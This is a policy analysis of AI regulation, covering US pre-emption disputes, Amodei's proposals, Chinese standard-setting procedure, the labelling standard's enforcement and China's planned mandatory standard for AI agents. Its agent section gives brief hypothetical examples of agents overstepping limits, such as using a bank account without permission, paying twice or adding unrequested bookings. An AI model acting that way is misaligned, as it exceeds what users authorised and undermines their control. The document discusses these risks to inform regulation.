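Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, but its members have not agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so agencies have to use powers Congress has already given them or win in court.

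In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The bill would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years but require audits of leading developers every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullock considers it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

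As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and may pass a federal AI bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House could respond coldly.

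### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed much stricter duties than those in SB 53. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
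- The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain capability thresholds, developers could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

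The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and states could go further than the federal minimum.

Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that good practice at one company can spread to others as they compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". But he accepts that commercial competition also works against good practice, and that AI is now advancing fast enough to make the trade-offs more acute. He rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He proposes the waiting period to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same.

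Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to the pressure to balance safety against investors' demands. The gap supports Amodei's case for a law, since even a company that wants a longer wait will not adopt one alone, but it also gives critics a reason to doubt how cautious he is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and he wants companies to stop altogether.

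Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example by creating costs that only the largest can afford. Sacks had set out his wider objections earlier in the autumn. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the fears about AI as "a panic". He thinks developers are responsible for safety, and would rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue, instead of requiring official approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

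Sacks made his most specific objection in October, to a bill drafted by Anthropic and leaked to Politico. The bill set the threshold above which a model counts as frontier at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, although he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Revenue thresholds are one way to protect small firms, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them the burden.

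People who want stricter regulation attacked the same draft as too weak. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft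 did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the October draft better than the November plan. The October draft would have set a high bar for government action and ended some state laws, both of which would have suited Anthropic. Under the November plan, officials could stop Anthropic's own training runs, and the waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the best model. Anthropic could still gain, because it already works with embedded evaluators and would have to change less than its rivals. That is a good reason for Congress to draft the details itself. Noah (2026) in effect recommends this in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, where he supports regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

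Liability, which Sacks prefers, doesn't fully replace advance rules either. It works for harms that a company can pay for. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter it enough.

### When to make a standard binding

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in 1980. Early on, a society can still change a technology easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become expensive. The case for waiting concentrates on the early ignorance and goes roughly as follows:

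1. Nobody has reliable methods for testing and controlling frontier models.
2. A law passed now would turn today's immature methods into duties.
3. Legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes.
4. A bad duty does more harm than a few more years without one.

The first premise is well supported. The second is true only of some laws, because a legislature does not have to prescribe a method. The third has exceptions. New York rewrote its law nine months before the duties applied, although it made them lighter. The main disagreement is over the fourth. A bad duty wastes money, takes skilled people away from better safety work and can give the public false reassurance. The expected harm from having no duty depends mostly on the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well.

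People who want to act early reason differently:

1. Frontier models could cause severe harm before a slower legislative process finishes.
2. Competition prevents companies from taking enough costly precautions by themselves.
3. Companies build staff, contracts and products around their current practices, which makes later change harder.
4. A law passed now would actually reduce the risk.

Amodei's waiting period is some evidence for the second premise, though OpenAI's decision to shelve a model shows that companies sometimes accept a disadvantage alone. The third has already come true in one respect, because companies got used to writing their own safety frameworks and California and New York then based their laws on that practice. The last premise is the weakest, because an early law can be too feeble to help. Hashim fears that such a law would also use up the political will for a stronger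 one.

The strength of each argument depends on the kind of rule the legislature writes. A rule on outcomes, such as a ban on models that give meaningful help with a biological weapon, doesn't prescribe a method, so it stays useful as methods change. But enforcing it requires reliable tests, which regulators still lack. New York's original ban on unreasonably risky models was a rule of this kind, and a court would have struggled to apply it.

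A rule on processes might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, publish how it tested for them and let an outsider check the work. This kind of rule suits early legislation best because the developer can improve its methods without breaking the law. However, a company can complete the paperwork diligently and still have poor safety, so the outsider's access and independence matter a great deal. SB 53 regulates processes in this way but does not require an outside check.

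Technical specifications are the easiest rules to enforce but usually the riskiest to adopt early. If a law named a benchmark and a passing score, developers could train their models to pass it, and better models might soon make the benchmark useless. Some precautions are settled enough to specify anyway, such as the British ban on default passwords. Strict control over who can copy model weights may also be settled enough.

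A regulator can easily count the 60 days in Amodei's waiting period, but someone first has to decide whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last one, and the methods for measuring that are still immature. Computing thresholds are easy to measure, but as computing gets cheaper they will cover more and more ordinary models, which is Sacks's complaint about the October draft. A legislature could reduce this problem by putting the duty in the statute and letting an agency adjust the number. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of who is covered, but the legislature has to enact it.

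## How China makes a national standard mandatory

Chinese officials can make a technical standard binding on a whole industry without new legislation, because the legislature has already given them a general power to do so. *The Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) bans making, selling, importing or providing any product or service that fails a mandatory national standard. The law reserves these standards for protecting health, safety, property, national security and the environment, and for meeting "the basic needs of economic and social management". That last purpose could cover most of what a regulator might ask of an AI company.

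### From proposal to publication

The State Administration for Market Regulation set out the procedure in its 2020 measures for managing mandatory national standards, *强制性国家标准管理办法*. The ministry or agency that regulates the field does most of the work. For both AI standards described below, that was the CAC or the committee it oversees, TC260. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) decides whether a project may start and publishes the finished text.

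| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | A ministry consults the rest of government, surveys companies and makes the case for a standard. | No limit |
| **Project approval** | The SAC invites comments on the proposal, then accepts or rejects it. | At least 30 days for comments (normally at least 7 in an emergency) |
| **Drafting** | The ministry writes the text, often through a technical committee such as TC260. | Normally up to two years from approval to the final text |
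| **Public comment** | The ministry publishes the draft, an explanation and a proposed transition period. | At least 60 days (normally at least 30 in an emergency), within the two years |
| **WTO notification** | The SAC notifies the WTO if the draft departs from international standards and would significantly affect trade. | Follows WTO requirements |
| **Technical review** | A technical committee examines the text. If there is none, the ministry appoints at least 15 experts. | Within the two years |
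| **Approval and publication** | The SAC numbers and publishes the standard with authority from the State Council, China's cabinet. | Normally up to two months |
| **Transition period** | Companies prepare. | No minimum or maximum |

Companies and citizens can suggest a standard too, but it goes ahead only if officials agree it is needed. The same technical committee may draft and review a text, as long as the people who wrote it do not review it.

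A proposal can spend years inside a ministry with no official deadline, because the SAC sets a deadline for each project only after approving it. On 27 June 2026, the SAC issued *《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划* (2026), a list of 29 new projects. Most have a deadline of 16 months, but the range runs from 8 months for electric wheelchairs to 18 months for the standard on AI agent applications.

Disputes between ministries can also cause delay, because any they cannot settle with the SAC's help go to a joint body of ministries. If the technical requirements change substantially, the ministry must repeat the public comment period and, where one was needed, the WTO notification. A ministry that is running late can ask for up to one more year. A project that used all the time normally allowed would therefore be published three years and two months after approval, and the transition period for companies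 would follow. The ministry can also propose dropping a project if it finds a serious problem or if policy changes.

Under the 2020 measures, every technical requirement in a mandatory standard must also be binding, verifiable and workable. A recommended standard can tell a company to "improve" its model's accuracy, but that is too vague for an inspector to check, so a mandatory standard would need a more specific requirement. This will make it hard to write a mandatory standard on frontier risk, because the tests for it are still unreliable.

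### Why penalties come from other laws

A GB standard does not itself set fines. Under the Standardization Law, a company that breaches one is liable in civil law, and other laws, such as those on product quality, import inspection and consumer rights, determine the punishment. Officials must also enter the breach in the company's credit record.

The 2020 measures require each mandatory standard to have a clear enforcement authority that can act against breaches under an existing law, regulation or ministry rule. This works well for a product such as a faulty kettle, but it is less obvious which law punishes a chatbot provider for a poor safety test, so the drafters have to find one. The ministry names the authority and the legal basis when it proposes the project, and again in the explanation it publishes with the draft.

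A standard can therefore fill in the details of a duty, but it can't easily create a new kind of offence. Suppose the CAC wanted a standard that made developers stop training a model once it showed a dangerous capability. If no law or rule let an authority punish developers who kept training, the CAC would first have to find or create a legal basis. This may be fairly easy, because a ministry's own rules count as a legal basis. The CAC could issue a rule and a standard together, as it did for labelling.

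China may also expand its legal basis for regulating AI. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in effect from January 2026 added a general clause on AI that commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight. In its May legislative plan, the State Council called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation but gave no timetable. A comprehensive law could set much clearer penalties for violating later standards.

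### What companies may do during the transition period

The ministry must justify the transition period it proposes, addressing the technical changes companies will need to make, the cost, and the time old products need to leave the market. The proposal comes out with the draft, so companies can object to the timing as well as the requirements.

When a new mandatory standard replaces an old one, companies may make and sell goods under either until the new one takes effect. The old standard lapses on that date.

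The 2020 measures contain no general exemption for goods that a company made lawfully before a new standard's effective date, and the Standardization Law bans the sale of anything that fails a standard in force. Unless the new standard allows extra time, the company has to sell any noncompliant stock before that date. Chinese law therefore has a transition period but no automatic grandfathering, in the sense used for the hypothetical developer Alder.

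Neither rule matters much to an AI company when a standard is the first on its subject, because the company has no earlier standard to follow and no unsold stock to clear. It has no obligations under the new standard until the effective date, and from that day its running service has to comply.

The wait between a standard's WTO notice and its entry into force varies widely by product. A 2025 notice for a Chinese draft standard on cars and light commercial vehicles proposed entry into force on 1 January 2028, at least two years later. The standard on labelling AI content took effect ten and a half months after its notice. The difference is reasonable, since a carmaker may have to redesign a vehicle and retool a factory, while a software company can add a label to every user's output with one update. The wait for a safety standard that required a developer to retrain its model would fall somewhere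 in between.

### Generative AI security: a recommended standard with official force

In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on the security of generative AI services, and that May it produced a draft national standard based on it. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, 14 months after the technical document, and it took effect on 1 November, which gave companies 190 days to prepare. But TC260 posted the text on its website only on 30 June, so a company that relied on the website had 124 days.

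Under the standard, before collecting training data from a source, a provider must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 listed risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme requests and answer all other questions, which discourages providers from passing the test with a model that refuses everything. The standard also requires checks for software vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors, but its main tests concern the content of training data and answers and have little to do with frontier risk.

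GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, but the CAC's filing system gives it force. The rules on generative AI, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms all require providers to file details with the authorities if their services can sway public opinion and therefore need a security assessment. The introduction to GB/T 45654 lists filing, testing and evaluation among the work the standard supports, and DLA Piper describes it as guidance on how to file.

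A company launching a chatbot for the Chinese public would therefore test it against GB/T 45654 and use the results in its filing. It could try another method, but it would have to persuade the officials handling its application that the method was as good. Most companies would follow the standard rather than put their launch at risk.

This arrangement lets the CAC raise its expectations without going through the procedure for a mandatory standard. The CAC also needs no separate penalty, because a company that cannot complete its filing cannot lawfully offer the service. Companies have less certainty, because meeting a recommended standard does not entitle them to approval and an official can ask for more.

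The filing system is also strongest before launch, but models change afterwards. In its note on the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models rapidly. The requirements do continue after launch. DLA Piper lists ongoing monitoring, evaluation and model updates among the matters providers must address.

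GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, but it may eventually become mandatory. The SAC's June 2026 list includes a project to replace a 2024 recommended standard on fitting orthopaedic braces with a mandatory one, and the same route is open for AI.

### Labelling AI content: a mandatory standard

China has made a standard for labelling AI-generated content mandatory. The CAC built on rules for synthetic media and generative AI that already required providers to label some content. A guide that TC260 published in August 2023, described in Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), explained how to label it. The mandatory version is GB 45438-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

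| Date | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2023 | TC260 published its voluntary guide. | |
| 14 September 2024 | Officials published the draft standard and draft labelling rules. | 386 |
| 17 October 2024 | The WTO circulated China's notice of the draft standard. | 33 |
| 13 November 2024 | The Chinese comment period on the standard closed. | 27 |
| 16 December 2024 | The WTO comment period closed. | 33 |
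| 28 February 2025 | The authorities issued the standard. | 74 |
| 14 March 2025 | The CAC published the final labelling rules. | 14 |
| 1 September 2025 | The standard and the rules took effect. | 171 |
| 13 February 2026 | News outlets reported the first major enforcement action. | 165 |

The consultation dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard* and, for the WTO notice, from the Bureau of Philippine Standards' *Notice to Relevant Stakeholders* (2024). Both comment periods lasted 60 days. The transition period lasted 185 days from the date of issue, and the process from public draft to binding duty took 352 days. Companies had known what officials wanted since the voluntary guide came out, two years before the standard took effect.

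The process was also fast partly because an inspector can verify nearly everything in the standard with a simple measurement or a few lines of code. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the height of the lettering on an AI-generated image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Each file must also contain hidden data that identifies the company that generated it.

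The standard relies on other laws for its penalties. The CAC and partner agencies issued its companion rules, *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which require providers to comply with mandatory national standards but set no fines. The rules direct internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under existing legislation. Companies must also submit material about their labels when they file with the CAC, and app stores must check labelling before they list an AI app, so a provider can face problems well before any inspection.

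### Enforcement of the labelling rules

Chinese authorities could enforce mandatory labelling as soon as it took effect on 1 September 2025, because older laws already gave them the powers to do so. Five and a half months later, in February 2026, regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 social media accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became mandatory. Those penalised had posted content, and some had also spread invented stories or impersonated public figures.

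The CAC moved on to AI providers in April, nearly eight months after the effective date. It found that three ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, had not labelled content properly. Officials summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, without giving details (Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026)). TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI rules and the labelling rules as the legal grounds. It does not list the standard itself, as expected, since the standard contains no penalties.

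Enforcement continued through the year. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a batch of cases that the CAC published on 15 September, which covered AI labels, security assessments and businesses that resell access to large models. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign's targets included false information, sexual content and harm to minors, so the total is not a count of missing labels.

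These cases show that the CAC will act against a large company soon after a standard takes effect. They are weaker evidence of whether the labels work, because none of the published totals gives the share of AI content that still goes unlabelled. A regulator can find an unlabelled video by looking at it, but a breach of a standard on testing or model security would be much harder to spot from outside.

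### Criticisms of the system

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, has made the most detailed criticisms. Officials accepted at least one outside request. SESEC reported that they received many comments on the first draft of the 2020 measures, published in October 2018, and that the next version extended the public comment period from 30 to 60 days.

Foreign participation has proved harder to fix. The measures promise foreign-invested companies an equal part in writing mandatory standards, but SESEC (2020) objected that many are excluded in practice. The drafting list for GB/T 45654 has 41 organisations, from DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and appears to include no foreign company. This is only weak evidence of exclusion, because the list does not show who asked to join, and GB/T 45654 is a voluntary standard, while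 the legal promise concerns mandatory ones. But a company that does not take part in drafting learns the details later than competitors that do, which matters when the transition period is only six months. A developer with no Chinese subsidiary has even less protection, though it can comment on a public draft, or through its government if China notifies the WTO.

SESEC also complained that the measures did not explain how old and new standards would coexist during a transition. This is only partly fair, because companies have an explicit right to choose between them. The complaint is stronger for unsold stock and for the length of the transition. The measures list factors for drafters to consider when setting that length, but give no formula.

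The WTO's treaty requires members to notify only those rules that may significantly affect trade and lack a matching international standard. SESEC's argument that China must notify all its mandatory standards, not only those with a "significant impact" on trade, therefore goes beyond the treaty. SESEC is more persuasive in pointing out that nobody has defined "significant", which leaves Chinese officials to judge.

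If a mandatory standard is unclear, the SAC can issue an official explanation with the same legal force as the standard. SESEC's last objection is that this is too slow for companies with urgent questions. On the labelling standard, for example, European companies asked how to label content that is partly human and partly AI-generated, and how a platform should decide whether to classify something as definite, possible or suspected AI-generated content (SESEC). The final standard gives each of the three categories a code number, but its definition of AI-generated content still does not mention mixed content.

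## China's mandatory standard for AI agent applications

China's next mandatory AI standard will cover agents, but so far it is only an approved project. On 27 June 2026 the SAC gave the CAC 18 months to have it written. There was no sign of a public draft by early December 2026, so outsiders can only infer its contents from official descriptions and guidance on agents that Chinese agencies have already published.

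### What the SAC approved

The Standardization Administration of China listed the project first of 29, under the number 20263116-Q-252 and the English title "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". Most of the other projects revise existing standards for products such as hedge trimmers and woodworking machines. The agent standard is new and is the only one of the 29 with a planned English translation. SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles, Photovoltaic* treats the translation as a sign that China wants to promote the standard abroad.

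The CAC is in charge, and its standards committee, TC260, runs the technical work. The lead drafters are China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator; the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI); and CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents. The developers of China's best-known models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not among them. More organisations may join, as the recommended standard on generative AI ended up with 41 organisations.

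According to a July 2026 report in the trade newspaper *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, the standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public. The report names four risks: information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools, and deviation from intent. For example, an agent that books hotels might send a passport number to the wrong website, access a bank account it had no permission to use, pay twice, or add a flight because it guessed that the user would want one.

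According to the newspaper, officials will probably use the standard for supervision, testing and market access. The mention of market access matters most to companies, because it suggests that an agent might have to pass tests before launch. GB/T 45654 already works roughly like this through the CAC's filing system, but a mandatory standard would give companies much less freedom to use another method.

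Because every requirement in a mandatory standard must be verifiable, some of the four risks will be easier to regulate than others. An inspector can check whether an agent asks before it pays, keeps a record of its actions and stops when told to. Deviation from intent is harder to test, since an instruction such as "find me somewhere nice near the station" has no single right answer. The drafters may settle for a requirement they can test, such as user confirmation before any costly or irreversible action. That would help only if users read the confirmation requests, and people who see many of them each day soon stop reading them.

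In July 2026 four engineers at China Mobile, the first-named drafter of the Chinese standard, submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an international body that develops internet standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 metrics in four groups, and methods that include static tests, dynamic tests and simulated attacks. The proposal has no official role in the Chinese project, and the drafters may use none of it. But it makes a standard with detailed technical tests more likely than one with only general principles, because China Mobile already has a list of things to measure.

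### The guidance so far

Chinese agencies published several other documents on agents in 2026, and TC260 had already covered the risks of AI in general.

| Date | Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Guidance | Risks in AI technology and its use |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Adds wider effects, such as those on employment, and loss of control |
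| 8 May 2026 | Implementation Opinions on agents | Policy document | Human control, security and promotion of agents |
| June 2026 | GB/Z 185-2026, in seven parts | National technical guidance | How agents identify themselves, connect and use tools |
| 1 July 2026 | Guide to deploying and using agents | TC260 practice guide | Security from first assessment to retirement |
| 15 July 2026 | Draft on grading AI applications | Draft recommended standard | Five levels of security risk |
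| Late July 2026 | Draft on agent interaction | Draft guide | How agents deal with each other and with outside tools |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Gives more attention to agents and robots |

None of these documents creates a legal duty by itself. The SAC approved the mandatory project eleven weeks before TC260 made agents the main focus of its framework, so officials are writing the guidance and the binding rules at the same time.

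#### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Both versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework list the risks of AI and recommend ways to reduce them. TC260 released the first version to help carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Research institutions and leading companies helped write the next version, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

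Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained version 3.0 of the framework, the latest, in an interview in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen thinks agents need a different kind of governance because they can now act in the physical world as well as produce text. Version 3.0 recommends stronger management of open-source software and supply chains. Wen says the framework is "not mandatory" but expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products.

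#### The Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026

The most detailed official position on human control is in the Implementation Opinions, which the CAC issued with the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation.

The Opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make on its own. The agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised. Even when it acts on its own, the user retains the right to know what it is doing and has the final say.

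The Opinions also call for tools that can detect an agent breaking the rules, intervene, block it and help the system recover. They call for people and software to review and intercept dangerous actions together. For important uses, the ministries want to "explore" using blockchain and related technologies to keep verifiable records of what an agent did.

These aims are sensible, but nobody could test a product against them yet. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which group. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, e-mail customers or approve loans, and the Opinions do not answer. They also don't specify what form logs must take, how long companies must keep them, or how quickly an agent must stop after a user objects. Where they only call for companies to "explore" something, they create no specific duty that a company could breach.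 The mandatory standard could turn these aims into precise duties, for example by requiring an agent to get fresh approval for every payment above a set amount.

The Opinions propose filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but mainly self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation for lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work. A mandatory standard for agents offered to the public would nonetheless cover many of those lower-risk products. The Opinions support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to the bilingual text from the newsletter Sinocism. The SAC instead approved a project for a general standard seven weeks after the Opinions. That standard could still be compatible with them if it sets a low minimum for all public-facing agents and leaves stricter rules to each sector.

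#### The technical guides

The State Administration for Market Regulation is coordinating 146 national AI standards projects with other agencies. In June 2026 the programme produced seven documents on connecting AI agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. They cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what an agent can do, and ways for agents to find each other, interact and call tools. News reports generally called them national standards, although they are only guidance. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports on their system of digital identities.

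Identity matters for safety because a log is of little use if investigators cannot tell whose agent acted. Suppose a shopping agent asks a payment agent to send money to a fraudster. With reliable identities, an investigator can trace the request to the shopping agent and its operator, and with good records can also find out why it made the request. The identity documents exist, but at a meeting on them that Xinhua reported in July, CESI's deputy head, Liu Xiangang, listed auditing and transactions among the basic standards still to be written. CESI is also a lead drafter of the mandatory standard, so it may have to specify what agents must record before the wider work on auditing is complete.

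TC260's guide of 1 July is for people and organisations that deploy agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* says it is meant to help them assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely and in line with existing laws. Careless use can make a safe product dangerous. For example, a developer's limits on an agent's permissions lose most of their value if an office manager gives the agent every password. The mandatory standard may not cover that manager, since it focuses on products and services for the public.

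The late-July draft covers agents that interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* describes it as echoing the mandatory project. Interaction between agents complicates the Opinions' rules on permission, because a user may authorise one agent that then passes part of the task to another the user has never heard of. The second agent needs only enough authority to do its part. The mandatory standard will have to address such transfers, because limiting one agent achieves little if it can ask another to do the prohibited task.

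The draft on grading could help regulators decide which agents need the strictest controls. It classifies applications by where people use them, what tasks they perform and how capable and autonomous they are, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026). It then combines the probability and severity of harm into five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and the overall grade is the highest level that applies. A developer might therefore lower an agent's grade by requiring approval before it acts. The draft attaches no penalties to the levels, but later rules could.

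### Two misreported dates

The text of the Opinions does not support the report in Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* that they became a binding regulation on 15 July 2026. It has no effective date, defines no offences and sets no penalties, and its last section leaves the ministries to coordinate the work and refine supporting policies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which appears on the Chinese government's website, calls them guidelines.

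The mistake probably comes from the interim measures on anthropomorphic AI, which Nair pairs with the Opinions. These measures cover services that interact with users as a person would, such as AI companions. They are a regulation and probably took effect on 15 July. A provider of an AI companion may therefore have had new legal duties from that date, but the Opinions did not create any for a provider of an ordinary office agent. The Opinions can still affect how officials treat the office agent, because they show which problems the CAC intends to look for.

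The other doubtful date is the deadline for comments on the draft on grading, which TC260 published on 15 July 2026. The deadline was almost certainly 13 September 2026, because that is 60 days after publication, the usual length of such a consultation. China Briefing gave the year as 2027 and took the "unusually long" 14-month period as evidence that TC260 expected a lot of input from industry. If the year is a mistake, that evidence disappears, and a company that relied on the later date would have missed the deadline by a year.

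### When the standard could take effect

The SAC should have the final text by 27 December 2027, eighteen months after 27 June 2026, and would normally publish it within two months. The transition period would follow. The standards on generative AI and on labelling each had transition periods of about six months.

| | Early case | On schedule | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public draft** | Mid-January 2027 | By about September 2027 | By about September 2028 |
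| **Final text reaches the SAC** | About May 2027 | 27 December 2027 | 27 December 2028 |
| **Publication** | Early July 2027 | Late February 2028 | Late February 2029 |
| **Transition period** | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Duties begin** | Early January 2028 | Late August 2028 | Late February 2030 |
| **Time since project approval** | 18 months | 26 months | 44 months |

In the early case, the CAC publishes a draft in mid-January and then moves as fast as it did on labelling, when 352 days passed between the public draft and the first binding duty. That pace is optimistic because the agent standard needs tests of behaviour, which are harder to write than labelling rules. The SAC also seems to expect the work to be hard, since it gave this project more time than any other on its list.

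In the late case, the CAC asks for the full extra year the procedure allows, and agents built into phones or cars justify a longer transition. A dispute between ministries or a second consultation could delay the standard further. The on-schedule case seems the best guess for now. The lack of a public draft after five months is not a sign of delay, because the CAC could wait until September 2027 and still meet its deadline if it then worked as fast as it did on labelling.

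In all three cases the duties begin after a large expansion in the use of agents. The State Council wants adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027, according to a CAC interview translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). If China meets that target, many companies will have built products and many users will have given agents access to their accounts before the standard applies. Developers would then have to change working products, which usually costs more than designing them differently from the start. A public draft in early 2027 would help even if the duties came much later, because developers could design for it before most of that expansion.

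### The rules that apply until then

Agent providers in China already have legal duties, mainly under laws written for other technologies. China Briefing lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the interim measures on generative AI, and USITO adds the Network Data Security Regulations. The labelling rules and the CAC's filing requirements can also apply to agents. A company that mishandles personal data can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

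Some agents face further rules because of what they do. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, by Barbara Li of the law firm Reed Smith, lists new rules on AI in finance and on anthropomorphic services among the changes of summer 2026. An agent that chats like a friend and also helps its user invest could come under several sets of rules.

Existing law covers the project's four risks unevenly. It covers information leaks best, since data protection law applies whether a person or an agent leaks the data. It partly covers permissions, at least where an agent takes personal data without consent or enters someone else's computer system. Coverage is probably weakest when an agent uses a permitted tool badly or misunderstands a request. If an agent buys 40 chairs when the user wanted four, the user may have a civil claim, but it is less clear that the developer has broken any safety rule.

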